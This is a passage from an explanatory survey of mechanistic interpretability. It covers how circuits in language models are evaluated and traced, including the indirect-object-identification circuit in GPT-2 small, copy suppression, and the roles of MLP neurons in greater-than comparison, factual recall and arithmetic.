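| Minimality | For every component $v$ in $C$, some $K \subseteq C\setminus\{v\}$ makes $\lvert F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)\rvert$ large | Both routes, $v$ in $C_1$ and $K = C_2$: $\lvert 0 - 3.5\rvert = 3.5$, so it passes |

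If a circuit gets a poor faithfulness score, it isn't enough for the task under that form of ablation. The model may still have a second route when the score is good, as the example shows. A circuit can also score well because its errors on different prompts cancel out in the average. If the model's logit difference is 3.5 on every prompt, a circuit that gives 5.5 on half of them and 1.5 on the other half is perfectly faithful by this formula. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out this weakness and prefer to measure the discrepancy on each prompt before averaging.

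A single set $K$ with a large discrepancy refutes the claim that a circuit is complete, but confirming the claim would require testing every set. Wang and colleagues couldn't feasibly do this for their 26 heads, which have about 67 million subsets, so they tested random subsets, whole classes of heads, and sets found by a greedy search for the worst case. Their circuit failed the greedy search test.

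Minimality shows that each component matters in at least one situation. It doesn't show that the circuit is the smallest that would work, and a component's effect can be tiny. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns similar criteria into statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. In two of the circuits, removing 20 per cent of the edges made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

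### Causal scrubbing and the induction head

The three criteria test which components belong to a circuit, but not what those components do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* addresses this by treating an explanation as a claim about which activations researchers can swap without changing the model's behaviour.

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model by replacing activations with others that should work equally well if the explanation is correct. Suppose the explanation is that a head passes on only whether the subject is plural. The head's output on "The keys on the cabinet" is then replaced with its output on a random prompt that also has a plural subject, such as "The dogs near the fence". For components that the explanation treats as irrelevant, the replacement can come from any prompt. If the model's performance drops, some of the replaced activations carried information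 that the explanation leaves out.

Redwood applied causal scrubbing to induction in a small language model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood, studied the same behaviour with a generalised form of path patching. They describe it as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing, because it tests which paths matter but not what they carry. The important paths get the real text and the unimportant ones get a different text. With $L$ for the model's loss on a token, the score is

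$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } |L_{\text{hypothesis}} - L|}{\text{average of } |L_{\text{baseline}} - L|}.$$

In the baseline, every path through the induction heads gets the different text, so a score of 0 means that the hypothesis does no better than assuming that these heads don't matter.

One test used a two-layer attention-only model with two induction heads, run on ordinary web text. The standard account, in which only the keys depend on an earlier head, explained just 28.2 per cent. Adding paths to the account through first-layer heads that attend to their own position, and so pass on the same token in altered form, raised the score to 48.6 per cent. Letting the heads match up to three recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2 per cent.

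To find what was still missing, the researchers looked at the words the reduced model predicted worst. Many were names that had already occurred, such as "Newport". One of the induction heads also raised the predicted probability of earlier tokens, whatever had preceded them. Including the paths for this behaviour raised the score to 73.5 per cent. This model does use the two-step algorithm, but the algorithm accounts for only a little over a quarter of what the two heads contribute on ordinary text.

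A low score refutes the hypothesis that the chosen paths are enough, but a high score is harder to interpret. A hypothesis that counts every path as important scores 100 per cent by definition, so the score means little without the number of paths. If the output follows the majority of several components, a hypothesis that includes any majority of them also scores 100 per cent, even though all of them take part.

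The score also applies only to the kind of text tested, so checking whether a result carries over to other text requires a separate experiment. Li and colleagues selected eight heads using prompts made of symbols, then ablated them while the model judged written reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they ablated random heads from the same layers.

### Causal abstraction

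In causal scrubbing, researchers predict that a swap will leave the model's behaviour unchanged, whereas in an interchange intervention they change a component that is supposed to matter and predict the new answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network.

Suppose a model answers 9 to "2 + 3 + 4", and a researcher hypothesizes that it first adds 2 and 3 and stores the result in a particular activation. For "6 + 1 + 9", that activation should hold 7. The researcher copies it from the run on the second prompt into the run on the first. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 7 + 4 = 11. That result is stronger evidence than restoring a lost answer, because 11 is not the answer to either prompt.

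If the model's answer differs from the algorithm's prediction, the activation doesn't play the proposed role on those inputs. The model may still use the algorithm and store the intermediate sum elsewhere. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because researchers have to choose which matches between algorithm and network to test, and a poor choice can miss an existing structure. Matching answers don't prove that the model uses the algorithm, because a different algorithm could make the same predictions for every pair of inputs tested.

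## What does a fully traced circuit look like?

The best-known traced circuit is the one GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object, while John is the subject.

The model is small and the task is simple. Every prompt comes from one of 15 sentence templates, filled with common first names, places and objects. Some prompts mention Mary first, as this one does, and others mention John first.

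On 100,000 such prompts, the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, by an average of 3.56 across all prompts. The right name's average probability was 49 per cent, because words such as "the" can also come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent, presumably because it counts a prompt as failed when any other token ranks first.

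Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit carries out a three-step algorithm:

1. Detect which name occurs twice (John).
2. Suppress that name.
3. Copy the other name (Mary) to the output.

### Twenty-six heads in seven classes

Several heads must act in sequence because the model can first detect the repetition at the second "John" but makes its prediction at "to". The table lists each class's role in the example sentence, with the inhibition heads under their full name, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject).

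| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Input from earlier heads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | none in the circuit | that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | none in the circuit | where the first "John" was |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | keys, from previous-token heads | where the first "John" was |
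| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | mainly values, from duplicate-token and induction heads | which name and position to avoid |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | queries, from S-inhibition heads | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | queries, from S-inhibition heads and name movers | the opposite of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies, mostly names | queries, from S-inhibition heads and, for the later ones, name movers | usually a copy of the attended name |

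The shortest path to the answer passes through three heads. At the second "John", a duplicate-token head attends to the first "John" and writes its position to the residual stream. At "to", an S-inhibition head attends to the second "John", and its value vectors carry this information to the "to" position. The S-inhibition head's output then feeds into the name movers' queries, which shifts their attention away from "John" and towards "Mary". The name movers' OV matrices copy "Mary" in a form that raises its logit.

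A second route begins at "went", where a previous-token head records that "John" came before. At the second "John", the induction heads match this record and attend to "went". An induction head would normally raise the logit of "went", but here the S-inhibition heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the output encodes that position.

Induction heads 5.8 and 5.9 and duplicate-token head 0.10 fit their classes only loosely. All three spread their attention over several tokens and contribute through the S-inhibition heads' keys. Head 0.10 doesn't detect repetition in random tokens, but on web text it attends from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence.

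### Working backwards from "Mary"

Wang and colleagues found the heads in reverse order, using path patching. Their changed prompts contained three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

The researchers first measured each head's direct effect on the logits. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The three heads that lowered it gave an average of 59 per cent of their attention to the correct name. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP sublayer and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and the unembedding. For these three heads, the name was among the top five logits in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

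They next asked what determines where the name movers attend. They tested only the queries because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that they expected the keys there to contain little about the task. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a strong effect. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so they named these four the S-inhibition heads.

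The S-inhibition heads depended mostly on their values, and tracing those values back revealed duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. Patching the induction heads' keys at "went" then revealed the previous-token heads. Induction heads could also have formed in GPT-2 through Q-composition, but patching their queries had no significant effect.

This evidence is strong on which heads matter and through which inputs. It is weaker on how the early heads work, because Wang and colleagues didn't check the weights of the duplicate-token and induction heads the way Elhage and colleagues did in their small model.

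### Which name to avoid, and where it was

An S-inhibition head could pass on the name "John" or the position of the first "John". To separate these two signals, the researchers replaced the output of all four heads with their output on altered prompts. Exchanging "Mary" and the first "John" inverts the position signal without changing the repeated name. Random names make the name signal uninformative, and repeating "Mary" instead of "John" inverts it. The resulting logit differences were as follows.

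| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the table as

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted name signal. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. The formula is too low in all six cases, by 0.28 on average, so it would fit better with a constant of that size. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses these two signals as its causal model of the task and searches every subset of the four heads for each signal.

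The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their output from prompts with altered positions had at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads in lowering the logit difference. Patching in their output from prompts with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The signal seems to encode the distance between the two Johns, because patching in the S-inhibition output from prompts with longer openings made no difference.

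### Where the circuit falls short

With every other attention head mean-ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56. The circuit also passed the minimality test, although its heads' contributions ranged from about 1 to 37 per cent of the original logit difference.

In the completeness tests, the circuit and the full model still behaved similarly after random subsets or whole classes of heads were removed from both. But the greedy search found sets of heads whose removal made their logit differences diverge by up to 3.09, which is almost the model's entire logit difference. One of these sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and such mixtures don't reveal what the circuit is missing.

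A smaller circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the negative heads, the backup heads and three loosely fitting heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's score. That makes it more faithful than the 26-head circuit, but less complete. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads easily exposed gaps in the smaller circuit, which is the reason to include the other 13 heads. When the greedy search chose which heads to remove, both circuits did about equally badly.

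The 26 heads reached 87 per cent with all twelve MLP sublayers still active. Removing the first MLP sublayer made the model prefer the wrong name. Removing any one of the other eleven had little effect, but removing all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit depends on MLP sublayers whose role Wang and colleagues did not explain.

### Backup heads and copy suppression

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated path patching on the ablated model and labelled eight heads with a large direct effect as backup name movers. Four of them behave much like ordinary name movers. Of the other four, heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names, 11.2 attends more to the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

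The word "backup" fits some of the eight heads better than others. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as two of the name movers and in an earlier layer than the third, so ablating the name movers can't change what these two heads output. Only the final layer normalisation can change how much they contribute.

The negative name movers were harder to explain. Removing both from the circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, above that of the full model. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce the penalty when it is wrong.

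*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it behaves more generally. When earlier components already predict a token that appears in the context, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses "love", which helps the model predict "war". In the name task, the layer-9 name movers have already written "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and suppresses it, though not enough to change the answer.

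The head's weights support this account. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, a query made from a token's unembedding vector matches that token's own key better than any other. For 84.7 per cent, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything except copy suppression from the head's direct output, 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions remained. But their filter was fairly loose, because it kept the head's output from the 5 per cent of context tokens that the model predicted most strongly, without testing how the head distributes its attention among them.

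Copy suppression also explains part of the recovery after the name movers are removed. With less "Mary" in the residual stream, the two negative heads have less to suppress, and McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the recovery to them. Backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so they attend to it more when the name movers are missing.

These findings don't establish why negative heads develop. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changes the model from overconfident to underconfident, which fits the hedging idea, but McDougall and colleagues list that idea as one of three theories.

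### A second "Mary"

If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating both names should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues added a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence in which John gives her something. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. The researchers had thus used the circuit to predict a weakness, though they admit that one could have found these examples without it.

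The same result is hard to reconcile with the three-step algorithm. When both names are repeated, suppressing every repeated name leaves no name to copy, yet the model usually still answers correctly. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the original circuit on similar prompts and found that it outperformed the full model.

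| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The circuit's advantage comes from the way researchers test it. The test keeps the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John" and mean-ablates it everywhere else. The repetition of "Mary" therefore never reaches the S-inhibition heads, and the test itself singles out "John" as the name to suppress. S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but attends more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit.

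Nainani and colleagues then restored the missing paths from the repeated "Mary", adding ten edges for each extra mention. The enlarged circuits reached 77 and 79 per cent of the model's logit difference. When the researchers repeated the path patching, they found the same name movers and S-inhibition heads, and all 26 original heads remained in use.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, but the algorithm needs an extra rule for choosing between two repeated names, and they found only parts of such a rule. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 favour the second "John" even in the full model, and previous-token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first. The model also does better when "Mary" comes first.

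### Different signals for different name orders

Name order also affects the circuit on the ordinary prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by finding which signals from earlier components made each head attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the right answer was the first or the second name.

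Name mover 9.9 appears in both groups but receives very different signals in each. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to". When the right name comes first, the signals relate to sentence structure more generally. A language model generated these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. The separation into two groups doesn't depend on the descriptions. Averaging over both orders, as Wang and colleagues did, would hide it.

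A single name mover may also have several functions. *Beyond Components* (2025) split the name movers' matrices into separate directions and found some that detect the start of the text and one that favours names and places over verbs and function words.

### The model's mistakes

Since the model is right on more than 99 per cent of the prompts, a rule that always gave the right name would agree with it almost every time. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored the 26-head circuit separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the circuit matched the model's answer on 99.5 per cent of the first group but only 15.2 per cent of the second. Under resample ablation, the figures were 91.2 and 40.6 per cent, so part of the gap depends on the ablation method.

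Zhang and colleagues then searched for the circuit's missing parts and added 63 nodes, each an attention head at a particular position. They tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts. Its agreement with the model rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent on the model's 225 errors and fell from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent on the model's correct answers. Adding random nodes of the same kind instead gave at most 41.3 per cent agreement on the errors, and biasing the circuit towards the wrong name gave 20.4 per cent.

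Most of the 137 newly reproduced errors involved the S-inhibition heads. Passing only their altered signal from the second "John" into the name movers' queries made the original circuit repeat 120 of them. The object often influenced this signal. In a sentence ending "gave a bone to", for instance, the researchers replaced the information from "bone" with what "snack" would have supplied. Such replacements corrected 107 of the 137 answers, but it is unclear which property of the object matters.

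A second cause was the name movers' keys, which Wang and colleagues had set aside. Restoring five first-layer heads at the correct name's position changed those keys, and the changed keys alone reproduced 35 of the errors. This result and the marking of "Kelly" that Franco and colleagues found are good evidence that the keys contain more information about the task than the original study assumed.

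These gaps matter because researchers now use the circuit to check automated methods. In *MechRL*, for example, Khadka (2026) counts recovery of the published components as evidence that a search program has found the real mechanism. But a program could recover all 26 heads and still miss what causes most of the model's errors. A program built on a language model might not even need to search. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 describing the circuit from memory, while wrongly crediting the work to Anthropic.

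## What do MLP sublayers do in a circuit?

The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads, but it fails if the model's MLP sublayers stop working. The answer, "Mary", appears in the prompt, so a head can copy it. When the answer isn't in the prompt, as with a sum or a fact about the world, the model has to produce it from its weights, and MLP sublayers do much of that computation.

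### Neurons as readers and writers

An MLP sublayer's output is a sum over its neurons, just as an attention sublayer's output is a sum over its heads. For GPT-2 small, leaving out a constant,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} \mathrm{GeLU}(p_i \cdot x + c_i)\; w_i .$$

Neuron $i$ reads the direction $p_i$ and writes the direction $w_i$. The dot product with $p_i$ measures how far the residual stream points along that direction, and $c_i$ sets a threshold. GeLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The sublayer multiplies $w_i$ by this activation and adds the product to the residual stream. Many papers call $p_i$ the neuron's key and $w_i$ its value, but these are unrelated to the keys and values of attention heads.

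The path algebra for attention fails at this nonlinearity because the effects of separate inputs are no longer additive. Suppose a neuron's threshold is $c = -1$ and two earlier heads can each add 1 to its input.

| Active heads | Neuron's input | Activation | Change from no heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Head A only | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Head B only | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Both | 1 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

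The separate effects add up to 0.32, but the joint effect is 1.00, so most of the activation depends on both heads acting together. This interaction also makes neurons useful, because a neuron can respond to a combination of facts that different heads have brought to the same position.

A neuron is easiest to interpret if it responds to one recognisable property of the text, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, each feature can be treated as a vector over the neurons, and the model can tell these features apart as long as each is rarely present.

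Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents each feature by activating two of them. The six possible pairs can represent six features, and each neuron takes part in three. If only one feature is present, the active pair identifies it, but if two features with no neuron in common are present, all four neurons are active, and two other pairs of features would produce the same result. The scheme therefore works only if features seldom occur together. Anyone who studies one neuron at a time will also find three unrelated causes for its activity, so many researchers replace neurons with learned features, for instance by training a transcoder to approximate the sublayer.

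### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

In an early circuit study that gave MLP sublayers a central role, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits these years into two tokens, so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. For a start year $Y$, they added up the probabilities of all later years and subtracted those of the rest:

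$$\sum_{y>Y} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y\le Y} p_y .$$

Over 10,000 sentences the model averaged 81.7 per cent, where 100 per cent would mean that only valid years got any probability.

The researchers found the circuit by path patching, using activations from sentences whose start year ended in "01". With these activations, a component that normally makes years after 32 more likely does the same for years after 1, including wrong answers. The MLP sublayers in layers 8 to 11 had the largest direct effects. They can't read from other positions, so they depend on seven heads in layers 5 to 9, which attend from the last position to the start year. Multiplying these heads' output by the unembedding gives "32" a higher score than any other token. The MLP sublayers then raise the logits of later years.

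| MLP sublayer | Years its output favours | Fall in score, direct path patched | Fall in score, paths through later MLP sublayers patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | no greater-than pattern | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | those after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | those after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | roughly the first 50 after the start year | not given | impossible |

When only the circuit's paths carried the real start year and the rest of the model received "01", the score was 72.7 per cent, or 89 per cent of the full model's. Swapping the two inputs lowered the score to −36.6 per cent, meaning the model gave invalid years more probability than valid ones. The test starts at the heads and leaves their inputs intact, so it does not cover how the year reaches them.

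No single neuron can compute greater-than, because its activation only scales a fixed set of logits. Take start years 1, 2 and 3 and end years 2, 3 and 4. One neuron could raise the logit of 4 for every start year, another could raise 3 when the start year is 1 or 2, and a third could raise 2 when it is 1. Their sum favours exactly the later years:

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&1&1\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0&0&1\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}1\\1\\0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

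The table's rows are start years and its columns are end years. Each neuron contributes a matrix of rank one, and the table has rank three, so it takes at least three neurons to produce. The real model does something similar but less tidy. In layer 10, most of the 3,072 neurons hardly matter for the task, and the outputs of the ten most important ones add up to a rough greater-than function.

It is less clear how these neurons use the year. In a two-dimensional projection of the MLP sublayers' input, the start years lie in order along a curve. Removing those two dimensions made little difference, although the ordering looks like a plausible basis for comparing years. Removing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output lowered the score only from 81.7 to 64.7 per cent.

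The model also uses the circuit on other prompts, including some where it leads to a wrong answer. On "The price of that [item] ranges from \$17YY to \$17", where YY stands for two digits, the circuit recovers 88.9 per cent of the model's performance. But on "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the model uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts a later year. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorised answers and a general ability to compare numbers. Researchers have since used the circuit to test programs that search for circuits automatically.

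### Recalling a fact

GPT-2 completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To find where such answers come from, Meng, Bau and colleagues added noise to the subject's embeddings in GPT-2 XL and then restored selected activations (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. The researchers proposed that MLP sublayers in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, which later heads copy to the last position. Zhang and Nanda later found that noise exaggerates the peak effect of the MLPs in the same model, so the size of the gap between MLPs and attention is uncertain.

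*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines what the subject's vector contains by multiplying it by the unembedding and counting how many of the top 50 tokens occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens include "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of tokens that occur in these passages approaches 50 per cent in later layers. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP sublayers to zero at the subject's position cut this share by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention sublayers cut it by less than 30 per cent. At that position the model has no information about which fact the prompt will ask for, so it seems to collect many.

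The right fact must then reach the last position. For 68.2 per cent of prompts, the model's final answer was the top token in at least one attention sublayer's output there, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP sublayers. Just before this step, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads don't simply copy the most prominent fact. In 30.2 per cent of these cases in GPT-2, a head's own weights linked the subject to the answer, so heads store some facts as well.

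Later work supports much of this account. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that early layers are important at the subject and later layers at the last token in every language model it tests. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) finds that information about the subject and the question moves to the last token in layers 10 to 20, in English and in other languages.

Researchers disagree about how the heads pick out the right fact. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up the Facts* that Pythia-2.8B adds together several partial answers. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads read the subject and raise the logits of related words, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Others read "country" and raise the logits of many countries, regardless of the subject. A third group does both, and MLP sublayers also raise many countries. "Italy" gets the highest total because both kinds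 of contribution raise it. Heads that read the subject may also extract facts irrelevant to the question. One still raises "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", which is hard to reconcile with a mechanism that retrieves only the requested fact.

The relative importance of attention and MLP sublayers may also depend on the model. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the restoration test on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the usual pattern, with MLP sublayers having the larger effect, but in models based on Qwen, early attention had the larger effect. But when they severed those attention layers, the effect hardly changed. They suspect the severing method is at fault, because switching off each sublayer's output gave results that agreed with the restoration test.

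Another explanation is that early attention assembles the subject's name from its tokens, and MLP sublayers then look up the facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) suggests this for a similar attention effect in GPT-J. In a path-specific test on that model, attention was also not an important mediator of recall. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines a model that fills in masked tokens instead of always writing from left to right, and in this model the two steps depend on each other. Restoring attention in the first layer had an effect of 0.238, compared with 0.781 for restoring the MLP sublayers in the next eight layers and 0.943 for restoring both.

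Meng and colleagues also tried to confirm their account by editing a fact, for example by moving the Space Needle to Paris. Let $W$ be one MLP sublayer's output matrix, $k$ its neuron activations for the subject, and $v$ an output that makes the model answer "Paris". The edit is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k},$$

where $C$ summarises typical activations and helps to protect other facts. Multiplying by $k$ gives $\hat W k = v$, as intended.

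The edits work, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit doesn't reveal where the fact was stored. For 652 facts that GPT-J knows, they compared how well editing a layer worked with how strongly the restoration test pointed to that layer. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the restoration result raised this to 94.8. Presumably, a strong new term in the residual stream can outweigh the old fact, wherever that fact came from.

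### Arithmetic as many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that heads and MLP sublayers divide the work of arithmetic much as they do in the greater-than circuit. In Llama3-8B, a few heads copy the numbers and the operator of "226 − 68 =" to the last position, where MLP sublayers from layer 16 onwards produce the answer, 158. When everything outside the circuit was mean-ablated, the right answer's normalised logit was 96 per cent of its value in the full model. About 200 neurons in each of these later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's neurons, were enough for high faithfulness.

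Each neuron seems to apply a crude rule. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders or patterns of digits. To see how such rules can give an exact answer, suppose three neurons each add 1 to the logits of the numbers they favour:

- results from 150 to 180
- results ending in 8
- results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3

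The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 satisfies the third. It gets a total of 3, and every other number gets at most 2.

An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the top neurons to at least one type of rule, although it accepted fairly loose matches and the researchers chose the types by looking at neurons. The ablations are better evidence. On problems to which a rule applied, removing all neurons of that type lowered accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. Problems the model got wrong had more applicable rules on average than those it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from having too few. However, the rules' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

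Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons handle arithmetic written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code in three Llama models. Llama-3-8B solved 75 per cent of multiplications in symbols, 97 per cent in code and 65 per cent in words. They identified the important neurons for each format and kept those common to all three. They then took problems that the model solved in code or words but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97 per cent of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

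The paper attributes such failures to different activations in a shared circuit, which is plausible for the neurons that produce the answer. But the copied activations already contain much of the answer, so the test can't show what went wrong earlier. For instance, the attention heads may not have passed the numbers along accurately in the failed run.

The neurons' roles also vary more across formats than the set of neurons does. On average, only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, though for addition the figure was 53.9 per cent. The rule types still overlapped well beyond chance, so many of these neurons keep part of their role when the format changes.

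### The case for neurons as units

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers have assumed. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is far larger than GPT-2. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the many small MLPs. Each neuron projects its input onto two directions, passes one result through a nonlinearity and multiplies it by the other, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

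In a sparsity test, ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. The same study then grouped each neuron's strong activations by role, meaning which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated texts can therefore still have a single role in the network.

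They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95 per cent accuracy, and could write text that activated it more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the ablation damage that such a replacement could repair.

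The 95 per cent figure is the least impressive of these results because the comparison was with random text, which seldom resembles the text that activates a given neuron. The replacement test is more convincing, though it covers only strong activations. Independent work also supports using neurons in circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are among the most common learned replacements for neurons.

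Superposition remains the main objection. The sparsity test doesn't answer it, since superposition depends on features being rare. In the example with four neurons, each neuron could be inactive most of the time and still serve three features. The finding that most neurons have one dominant role addresses the objection more directly, but it depends on how finely the researchers divide roles. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic. A circuit diagram that gives such a neuron a single label will be wrong for some texts.

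## Do the same circuits appear in larger models and other tasks?

Many of the best-studied circuits come from one very small model, GPT-2 small. A circuit's heads could also serve a second task in the same model. Independently of that, another model could run the same algorithm on different heads.

### Heads that serve several tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They compared its name-completion circuit with its circuit for naming the colour of an object mentioned in the prompt, and found that 78 per cent of the heads were the same. In both tasks the model has to pick out one of several items and copy a word, so it may use the same algorithm for both. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) cites this result and points out that the shared heads might instead be ones the model needs for nearly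 any task.

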